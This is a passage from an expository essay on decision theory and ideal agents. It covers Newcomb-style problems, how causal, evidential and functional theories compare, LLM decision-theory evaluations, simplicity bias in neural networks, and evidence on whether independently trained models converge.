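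These agents can still disagree where the evidence doesn't settle a question. Logical inductors with different trader orderings can converge to different probabilities for statements that can't be proved or refuted. Infra-Bayesian agents that meet the same guarantee can act differently when the world is more favorable than the worst case. Dogmatic priors are still possible in mixtures over oracle programs, so two agents that use such mixtures can disagree forever about an action neither has tried. When the world contains other agents, the choice of oracle can matter as much as the choice of reference machine does for AIXI, because it may determine which of several equilibria the agents reach.

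The example of the two cars shows that different reflective oracles can lead agents to act differently. A condition that singled out one oracle would be strong evidence for a single ideal agent inside the world, if people could defend that condition without already preferring one side of the road.

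## Decision theories and the ideal rational agent

Two agents with the same prior, oracle and goal can still choose differently. An agent with one mixture over whole universes treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. The mixture doesn't determine whether the agent should choose an action because it is evidence of a good outcome, and decision theories give competing answers to that question.

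Agents that follow any of these theories pick the action with the highest expected utility. The theories differ in how an agent supposes that it takes each action. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* calls this a supposition rule and defines it by what the agent imagines to be different, what it holds fixed and what it lets vary along with the choice.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known test case for decision theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed the agent's choice. If the predictor guessed that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 in that box. If it guessed that the agent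 would take both, it left the opaque box empty.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe such problems with a hidden state *s*, which here is whether the opaque box is full. Evidential and causal decision theory give an action *a* the values

$$V_{\text{evi}}(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(s,a) \qquad V_{\text{cau}}(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(s,a)$$

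where *u*(*s*, *a*) is the expected utility of the action in that state. An evidential agent supposes that it has learned of its own choice and revises its belief about the box accordingly. A causal agent changes only its beliefs about things its action would cause, and the action can't change what is already in the box.

The evidential agent values taking only the opaque box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. It values taking both at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it takes only the opaque box. The causal agent takes both, because together they always contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. If it thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, it expects $501,000 from both and $500,000 from one.

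In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. Many who favour two boxes accept that people who take one end up richer, but say the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Everitt and colleagues point out that the predictor needs very little skill. With these sums, an accuracy just above 50.05% is enough to make the evidential agent take one box. They compare the predictor to an employer predicting whether employees are trustworthy.

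### Kittens and a bomb

Evidential agents look worse in a problem about a parasite. In an imaginary world, half of all people have a parasite that makes them fond of cats and also makes them ill, which lowers their utility by 10 units. When given a kitten, 80% of infected people pet it, compared with 20% of healthy people. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit and can't cause an infection.

The evidential agent values petting the kitten at −7, because it would then be 80% sure of having the parasite, and values leaving the kitten alone at −2. It leaves the kitten alone to avoid bad news about something it can't change. The causal agent values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so it pets the kitten. Evidential theorists often reply that the parasite works through a desire to pet kittens, so an agent that has already noticed this desire in itself learns nothing more from petting one.

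Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017 to get the better result in both problems. A functional agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that may run in several places. It chooses the output that would have the best results if every copy and accurate simulation of the procedure gave that output too. The predictor must have modelled the agent's procedure, so the agent takes one box. The parasite's presence doesn't depend on the procedure, so the agent pets the kitten.

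Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent picks a policy using the beliefs it had before it observed anything, and then follows the policy whatever it observes. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails has nothing to gain by paying. The updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950.

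Functional theory uses such earlier beliefs too, and the philosopher William MacAskill criticized it for this in 2019. In his example, an agent must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but a predictor who has since died put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted "right" and put the bomb in the left box. The functional agent still takes the left box and burns to death, because a policy of taking it saves $100 in almost every case. MacAskill finds this choice absurd, since the agent knows where the bomb is. Defenders reply that an agent with this policy would almost never find such a note.

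| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Kitten | Pet it | Leave it | Pet it |
| Bomb, after reading the note | Right | Right | Left |

### Decisions in sequence

Newcomb's problem involves one choice, but AIXI makes a long series of them. Everitt and colleagues extended evidential and causal decision theory to this setting and found that evidential theory has two extensions. An action-evidential agent revises its belief about the hidden state using its next action. A policy-evidential agent uses its whole plan for the future, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Causal theory has only one extension, because a causal agent doesn't treat its next action or its plan as evidence about the hidden state.

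The two kinds of evidential agent choose differently when a doctor can cure the parasite for a fee of 4. Healthy people always meet a kitten later, and infected people meet one a fifth of the time. Both agents plan to leave any kitten alone. The policy-evidential agent already counts this plan as a sign of good health, so it values staying at home at −3.5 and doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent will count it only when it meets a kitten, so it values staying at home at −4.3 and pays for the cure.

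Both evidential agents also refuse a free look into Newcomb's opaque box, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents. They expect $990,000 if they don't look and about half as much if they do. Beforehand, a policy-evidential agent also expects $990,000 from the policy "look, then take one box anyway", but it would abandon that policy once it had looked.

AIXI is closest to causal decision theory. Wyeth and Hutter call its mixture "explicitly causal" because it weights hypotheses by how well they predicted the agent's percepts and doesn't treat the agent's actions as evidence. Joint AIXI does treat its actions as evidence, so it follows a kind of action-evidential decision theory.

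This doesn't mean that AIXI would always take both boxes. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal and action-evidential agents agree if the model contains only one hidden state, and they consider it an open question what a modeller should put in that state. A program in AIXI's mixture can omit the filled box and simply pay $1,000,000 whenever the agent takes one box and $1,000 whenever it takes both, with a small chance of an exception. After many rounds in which AIXI had tried both choices, this short program would fit the results well, and AIXI would take one box. In its first game, AIXI's choice depends on how its reference machine weights the programs.

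### Three attempts to pick a winner

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer argued in 2021 that a seller can extract money from causal agents. The seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. She has predicted the buyer's choice with 75% accuracy and has put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to buy. At least one box must contain $3, so a causal agent always thinks that one box has at least an even chance of containing it. An even chance of $3 is worth $1.50, so the agent buys that box. But the box it buys contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so the agent loses 25 cents on average.

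The seller can also make the loss certain. After making her prediction, but a day before the sale, she offers to cancel it for 20 cents. The causal agent expects to buy and lose 25 cents, so it pays, although it could have kept the 20 cents by simply not buying. Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a money pump.

A causal theorist can answer that the seller profits from knowing something the buyer doesn't. A buyer who chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict would gain 50 cents on average. In 2015 Conitzer had described bets that also drain money from an evidential agent, if someone erases its memory between bets.

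Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare how well agents do overall. They limit the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the results depend only on what an agent would do, not on how it arrives at its choice. Without this limit, a predictor who hated functional agents could make any of them poor. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional agents do best in fair problems.

MacAskill and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz dispute the comparison. Among agents facing the same boxes with the same contents, those who take both are always $1,000 richer. Functional agents do better on average because they more often find a full box. The two sides disagree about whether that counts as choosing well, so the scores can't settle the question.

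MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a physical object runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. It may be computing the same function as ours in a different notation, or a different function in the same notation. A functional agent needs to know which function an object computes, because that determines whether the object shares its choice. The same difficulty arose in choosing between a reference machine and its copy with flipped outputs.

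The third argument is that an ideal agent shouldn't want to become a different kind of agent. Everitt and colleagues give causal agents a chance to change before the predictor makes its guess. For $300,000, an agent can sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent expects only $501,000 without the contract, so it signs, takes one box and gets $700,000. An evidential agent would take one box anyway, so it doesn't sign and keeps the $300,000.

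A causal agent free to rewrite itself would not become a functional agent. In Newcomb's problem, it would take one box only if the predictor examined it after the change, since the change can't affect earlier predictions. Schwarz argues more generally that a disposition can be beneficial without making each resulting act rational. If he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares about others.

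Dai himself wrote in 2023 that updateless theory had left decision theory more puzzling than before. In one of his examples, a population that is 90% updateless and 10% causal plays the prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell which agents are which. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. The updateless agents cooperate, since they would get only 1 each if they all defected. They average 1.8, while the causal agents who exploit them average 2.8. Dai also worries that updateless theory has no place for goals that refer to oneself, such as wanting to survive, which most people have.

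### Three problems instead of one

Wyeth thinks these arguments go wrong by treating several problems as one. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, he distinguishes choosing the best action, choosing the best policy when others may know the policy, and building the best physical agent. He counts causal theory as an answer to the first problem and functional theory as an answer to the second, with evidential theory somewhere between them. He says AIXI is "arguably" the general solution to the first problem, and that nobody has a general solution to the other two. *Coherent Care*, an essay on what decision theory is for, lists three goals that very roughly match his three problems.

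Wyeth would take one box himself, but for a causal reason. If the predictor works by simulating him, he thinks there is a 50% chance that he is in the simulation, where his choice determines what goes into the real box. This reason would not apply if the predictor read his neurons without simulating him, so his answer depends on how the predictor works, which is left open in the usual story.

On the third problem, he doubts that any solution could be as general as AIXI, because the best thing to build depends on the world, and might be a boat if a flood is coming. In a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?*, he accepts functional theory as correct within its domain but thinks the domain is narrow, because an agent can seldom work out how its choice is logically connected to the choices of other agents unless they are exact copies of it. He also notes that updateless theory,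 which seems to be one way of making functional theory precise, has several versions that aren't equivalent.

Not everyone accepts Wyeth's division. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* proposes a policy-based causal theory for AI systems that gives priority to predictors and simulations of the agent. If it works, a causal agent could handle some of the cases that Wyeth assigns to the second problem.

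### What language models choose

Language models increasingly deal with copies of themselves, which makes Newcomb-like problems practical for them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic found, in evaluating Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Oesterheld and others first established this trend in 2025.

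Such attitude scores are imprecise because, as a discussion of the evaluation in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* explains, some questions are about something other than the theories. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to act more in line with causal theory than with evidential theory. Asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer, Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. That counts as a causal answer, but a model could give it without accepting causal theory.

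Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of attitudes. They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six models never cooperated at 0% similarity, cooperated more as it rose, and cooperated every time from somewhere between 60% and 80% upward. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the common good. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs in Dai's example, cooperating is then worth 2*b* at a similarity of *b* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. A few models assumed that the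 other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%.

Two models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, often reasoning, as a causal agent would, that it couldn't affect the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

The results don't show that the cooperative models follow evidential theory consistently. An evidential agent would ignore a score that carried no evidence. Kundu and colleagues also told models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how another player will choose. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to these scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognized them as noise, but cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

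If language models came to agree on one decision theory as they improved, that would support the view that the world and training determine the limit that agents approach as they improve. So far the models disagree, and any agreement could come from the arguments about Newcomb's problem in their training data.

The dispute between the theories would end if someone found a way to compare them that didn't already assume what an agent should hold fixed when it imagines choosing differently. Even without one, a proof that the theories agree in every situation a real agent is likely to meet would make the choice between them unimportant in practice.

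## Neural network biases as a choice of reference machine

People who train language models choose an architecture, meaning how the network's units connect and what each unit computes, and give it random weights before training begins. These choices make some behaviours far more likely than others, even though they don't write down a universal prior. Several researchers compare this bias to a reference machine's bias towards short programs. If the comparison holds, the dispute about reference machines also applies to real systems.

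### Random weights as random programs

Solomonoff's prior comes from feeding random bits to a machine and recording what it prints. We can likewise feed random weights to an architecture and record which function the network computes. The prior probability of a function *f* is then the share of weight settings that compute it:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[N_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here θ is a setting of all the weights, *p*(θ) is their initial distribution, and the indicator is 1 if the network with those weights computes *f* and 0 otherwise. The architecture corresponds to the machine, the weights to the program, and the initial distribution to the coin.

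A single artificial neuron is small enough to check by hand. It multiplies each of two input bits by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. The two weights and the offset are each −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, which gives 27 settings. A second neuron is identical except that it also outputs 1 when the total is exactly zero.

| Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | Settings, first neuron | Settings, second neuron |
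|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Always 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Always 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | Both bits are 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | At least one bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | The bits differ | 0 | 0 |

Of the other ten functions, nine have one setting on each neuron and "the bits are equal" has none. On either neuron, 16 of the 27 settings compute one of the two constant functions, which are the simplest.

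Suppose the training data map 00, 01 and 10 to 0, and we draw settings at random until one fits. The first neuron will then output 0 for the unseen input 11 with probability 12/13. The second will always output 0, because none of its settings computes "both bits are 1", so it can never learn the right output if that is 1. Exchanging 0 and 1 in the outputs turns one neuron's prior into the other's, as with Müller's flipped copies of a reference machine, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either prior.

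### A ceiling on complicated functions

No architecture with a short description can make a complicated function likely. Suppose a program of *K*(*P*) bits contains the description of the architecture and works out all the probabilities. By a standard result in coding theory, about −log₂ *P*(*f*) further bits are enough to pick out *f*. The shortest program for *f* can't be much longer than the two together, so

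$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f) + K(P) + c}$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on the reference machine. The architecture enters through *K*(*P*), much as an interpreter does in the invariance theorem.

This is only an upper limit. A distribution that gives every function the same probability also satisfies it, yet has no useful bias. The limit is also uninformative for small networks, because describing an architecture might take several hundred bits, while a 128-bit table can specify any yes-or-no function of seven bits. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether networks really favour simple functions.

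In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis found that they do. They used ReLU units, which output zero for a negative total and leave a positive one unchanged. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the architecture, not the function. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so K̃ is a substitute based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which common file-compression programs use. To compute it, one lists the function's outputs in a fixed order and measures how much new pattern appears along the list. For ReLU networks, the starting distribution of the weights made little difference.

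### Turning the bias down

Nobody could change the bias much in the 2018 work, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they did well on new data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues, including Valle-Pérez and Louis, found a way to weaken the bias. Their networks used tanh units, which squash each unit's summed input into the range from −1 to 1. If the starting weights are widely spread, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the functions the network computes become more erratic.

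The test networks had seven input bits and ten layers of 40 units, giving about 15,000 weights, enough to compute every one of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The team sampled 100 million random weight settings to estimate the prior. They then trained two versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 in one version and 8 in the other. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better on the other half than guessing.

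On simple target functions, the version with the narrow spread made far fewer errors than the one with the wide spread. Both did badly on very complicated targets, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorems.

The wide version still had a strong bias. Its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough to make a random network likely to compute a simple function, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows like 2ᴷ. If each has a probability near 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured nearly this flat pattern in the narrow version. If the probability falls only as 2⁻⁰·⁸ᴷ, level 100 has about a million times the total weight of the simplest level, so a random network almost always computes something complicated. The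 difference persisted after training. In one variant with 100 training examples, none of the 10,000 solutions sampled from the narrow version had complexity above about 70, and none of the 10,000 from the wide version had complexity below it.

The same pattern appeared with images. The team trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs until they classified every training example correctly. Networks made more errors on new images when their starting weights were more widely spread or when they had more layers. When the team corrupted a quarter or half of the digits' labels, which makes the target more complicated, the strongly biased networks' advantage shrank.

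These experiments are good evidence that an architecture and its starting weights amount to a choice of prior, and that the choice affects what a network learns. However, the team could easily weaken the bias but couldn't make it much stronger than 2⁻ᴷ.

Architectures also differ in which functions they make simple. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer reads every input, and the starting weights treat all inputs alike. The network therefore learns equally well when the pixels are rearranged in the same way in every photograph. A convolutional network, whose units read small patches of neighbouring pixels, does much worse on the rearranged photographs. Its bias towards simplicity favours functions that use patterns among neighbouring pixels, a little as a reference machine with a built-in word for green favours the hypothesis that emeralds are green over the hypothesis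 that they are grue.

The evidence for language models is related but less controlled. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real data tend to have low complexity and that machine-learning models are biased toward such data. They also reported that language models tend to generate simple sequences even before training.

### Program length and the shape of the loss

A second, mathematical link between networks and Solomonoff's theory comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to study models in which many different weight settings do equally well. Singular learning theory measures how much of the weight space is nearly as good as the best point.

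Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*. If its loss above the minimum is *a*² + *b*², only weights close to a single point have low loss, and the share of settings with a loss below ε shrinks in proportion to ε. If the loss is *a*²*b*², every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 reaches the minimum. The low-loss region is a cross, and its share shrinks roughly as the square root of ε. The exponent of ε is the learning coefficient λ, which is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. When the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum, as in the first case, λ is half the number of weights, so 2λ can serve as an effective count of weights for other models.

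Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove that λ also limits the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. On *n* independent examples from a fixed source, let *S* be its total log loss and *B* that of the model's best weights, both measured with natural logarithms. Then

$$S - B \le \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln(\ln n) + C$$

where *C* stays bounded as *n* grows and *m* is a further number that the geometry determines, 1 for the single point and 2 for the cross. After a million examples, the terms in λ and *m* come to about 20 bits for the first model and 6 bits for the second.

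The proof builds a program that imitates a Bayesian learner with the given model by drawing weights at random from the model's prior and then generating data from them. No program can write out continuous weights in full, so this one fixes only their leading digits at first and adds more as the data grow. At step *t*, this causes an error of at most 1/*t*² in the logarithm of the probability. The errors add up to at most π²/6 nats, or about 2.4 bits, however long the program runs. Solomonoff's sum contains this program, so his predictor's total log loss exceeds the Bayesian learner's by at most the program's length in bits plus 2.4.

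The formula combines program length with the geometry of the loss, but it gives only an upper limit on Solomonoff's extra loss. If the data are fair coin tosses, for example, a short program with no weights predicts them as well as anything can, so the extra loss stays below a constant while λ ln *n* keeps growing. The theorem also covers a learner that averages over all weights, whereas training settles on one setting. Unlike the analogy with reference machines, Troiani and Murfet's construction makes the architecture part of one program in the mixture, and *C* accounts for the length of its description. Changing the architecture therefore changes the hypothesis but not the reference machine.

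### Networks trained as universal predictors

Ebtekar and colleagues claim, more ambitiously, that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Their theorem is about an uncomputable predictor with access to everything the learner knows, not a neural network. They describe their evidence about networks as preliminary.

Networks can approximate any function, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that histograms can too, so this alone doesn't explain why networks succeed on new data. They rely more on a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that, in a wide network, an unexpectedly large part of the weight space computes functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Random weights that fit the data are therefore likely to behave like a small network, and small networks can encode small logical circuits. A 2026 paper by Arthur Jacot connects the size of a residual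 network's weights, under certain assumptions, with the size of the smallest circuit for the same function. Ebtekar and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the bias extends to all short programs, or that ordinary training keeps Jacot's measure of weight size small.

Researchers can also train a network directly to approximate Solomonoff's predictor when it continues a new sequence. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) ran random programs under a time limit and trained a network to predict their output, using no real data. In 2026 Aditya Cowsik and colleagues extended the method by improving the program generator along with the network.

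Ebtekar and colleagues identify a gap in the support that these results seem to give to a single ideal. However many sequences a network has seen, its training data don't determine how it behaves on others. Its success on new sequences must therefore come partly from a bias it had before training, and the origin of that bias needed explaining.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A reference machine must be able to imitate every other machine for the invariance theorem to hold. A network of fixed size that answers in a single pass performs a fixed number of operations, so it can't imitate every program. Two such networks can disagree forever, as the two neurons do about whether "both bits are 1" is possible. A language model that writes out intermediate steps comes closer to a universal machine, because it can keep computing as long as it has room to write.

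Solomonoff's prior also ignores running time, and the complexity measure in the experiments ignores most programs. For example, a function of 20 bits could have the first 2²⁰ binary digits of π as its outputs, listed in order. A program of a few thousand bits can print that list, but Lempel–Ziv compression finds almost no repetition in it. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, but every computable measure misses some patterns. So the experiments establish a bias towards functions with patterns that a simple compressor can find.

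Training a network by gradient descent also differs from drawing random weights until the network fits the data, but in the Boolean experiments the two methods produced similar distributions of functions. An earlier comparison by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and others found the same, to a first approximation, for many architectures and data sets. But Mingard and colleagues think that much of the progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias of the random starting weights. If so, the weight prior describes only part of a large model's inductive bias.

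Finally, data can outweigh the starting point, as in Young's average over reference machines. If the source of a billion documents has a complexity of ten million bits under the initial weights, the average extra loss is at most 0.01 bits per document. On this view, a pretrained model is the reference machine for its next task, and fine-tuning changes the machine again. A behaviour to which the model gives a probability of one in a thousand needs only about 10 bits of evidence to become likely, so a few informative examples can elicit it.

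This weakens the architecture's influence on familiar material but doesn't remove it. The bound covers documents from the same source as the training set. Ebtekar and colleagues also extend the no-free-lunch theorems to learning from one problem how to approach the next, so even this kind of learning needs some bias that comes before all the data. In their toy model of evolution, creatures survive a day if they correctly answer that day's question. If the first population contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

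### Simple in which language?

Andrew Gordon Wilson's 2025 paper *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that the success of large networks needs no new theory. A learner can keep a very flexible set of hypotheses as long as it has a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit, and large networks have such a preference. A standard bound puts this in numbers. With 95% confidence, a hypothesis of complexity *K* that a learner chooses after seeing *n* independent examples has an error rate on new examples of at most

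$$\text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

For a hypothesis of 10,000 bits and a million examples, the second term is about 6 percentage points. If the same hypothesis takes 200,000 bits in another language, the term is about 26 points. Both bounds are valid, but the looser one is not very useful.

The formula therefore explains why a preference for simplicity helps if the truth is simple in the learner's language, but not why the truth should be simple in that language. Ebtekar and colleagues ask Goldblum and colleagues "low complexity relative to what, and why". Citing the past success of networks in reply is itself an induction from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to what the learner can already access.

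Sterkenburg applies the objection to the Boolean experiments. He finds it interesting, and possibly significant, that some networks have a prior like that of a popular compression algorithm and that this prior suits real data. But since every learner favours what is short in some code, he doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat this prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. He sees finding the bias as a first step, after which we still need to learn which kinds of data it suits. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) themselves left open whether the connection with Solomonoff induction was "superficial or profound".

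Wilson and Sterkenburg disagree less than this suggests. Wilson's account needs only that the preference suits the data, and it would work just as well if there were many ideals. The experiments add a reason why engineers end up with similar preferences. A network with the wrong bias does badly on real images, so they stop using it. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of networks across the sciences reflects something deep about the structure of nature. If so, that structure has determined the choice of reference machine, which fits the fourth position better than the first. Selection by performance can test a bias only on problems that people have already tried.

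One could settle the matter by measuring the priors of very different architectures on the same large set of functions, including functions that no existing task depends on. If all the architectures that learn well gave each function probabilities within a few dozen bits of one another, the choice between them would hardly matter. Gaps of thousands of bits would mean that each architecture has its own ideal.

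## Do independently trained models converge?

Networks with different starting biases could still end up alike after training on enough data. Researchers check this by comparing the networks' internal representations or their answers.

### Two measures of similarity

One measure, nearest-neighbour overlap, takes each input in a test set and finds the *k* others that each network places closest to it. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common. Another, centred kernel alignment or CKA, uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, near and far:

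$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2 \;\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Here *K*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between inputs *i* and *j* in one network, after subtracting averages, and *L*ᵢⱼ is the same for the other. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose two networks each represent six photographs by a single number:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
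| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Both networks place the robin next to the sparrow, the cat next to the dog and the car next to the truck, so with *k* = 1 the neighbour overlap is 1. CKA is only 0.25 because A puts the pets between the birds and the vehicles, while B puts the vehicles in the middle.

If we shuffled B's photographs at random, each measure would average 0.2, so the overlap of 1 is far above chance and the CKA of 0.25 is barely above it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that with *n* inputs the chance level of neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), however large the networks are. The chance level of CKA rises with the networks' width, the number of values in each representation. Two networks that output 1,024 values of noise for each of 1,024 inputs would have a CKA of about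 one half.

### The 2024 comparison

Huh and colleagues began with 78 vision models. They measured neighbour overlap between the models on 1,000 photographs of places and tested each model on 19 classification tasks. Models that did well on more tasks were more alike.

They then gave image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each pair of models they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, using ten neighbours, and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16, which is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with a lot left to explain.

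They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### Correcting for size

Keeping the highest score inflates the result, because deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to choose from. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the best of 1,024 chance scores will be well above average. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both width and depth by assigning the captions to the wrong pictures many times and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. They then set zero at the level τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed:

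$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

The correction turns a raw score of 0.6 into 0.2 when τ is 0.5. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

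Agreement about neighbours may also depend on the number of candidates. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may be close only because there is nothing closer. With more pictures of cars, the nearest neighbour in an image model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two image models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

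The score for images and text was still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection that large. It also stayed stable as the collection grew, when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. The two models roughly agree on which 150,000 items are most like a given one, but hardly at all on which ten are. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the 2024 study and the correction by Gröger and colleagues both measured this coarse agreement.

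On a standard set of labelled photographs, longer captions increased the agreement between image and language models until they reached between 100 and 250 words. At that length, agreement on the full ordering of distances was only 51–58% of the agreement between two image models. On CKA, which depends mostly on the broadest differences between inputs, it was 83–92%.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the 2024 study. Among the newer models, those that did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning were no longer more aligned with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. With Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, the correlation between alignment and results on a general-knowledge test was 0.46. With detailed captions written by people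 it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when those captions were cut to a tenth of their length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with results on a mathematics test.

With good captions, the best pairs scored above 0.3. That is higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match pictures with captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 scored by two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 picture-caption pairs at a time, so the trend they recovered again concerns coarse agreement.

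Training isn't the only source of similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found an average CKA similarity of 0.864 for untrained networks with random weights, but only 0.612 for trained ones. By contrast, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that untrained networks score almost zero on its own measure. So how much of the similarity comes from learning depends on the measure. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that if we count two representations as the same whenever a linear map converts one into the other, sufficiently wide networks will generally count as the same on any small set of inputs, whatever they have learned.

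### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks arrange the same things in nearly the same pattern, we should be able to match the patterns without knowing which points correspond, as one might match two unlabelled maps by their coastlines. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text embeddings, the representations that search engines use to find passages with similar meanings.

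A translator network received a million passages in one model's embedding space and another million in a different model's, with no passage in both. It was trained to produce embeddings that a second network could not tell from genuine ones, to recover the original embedding after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages.

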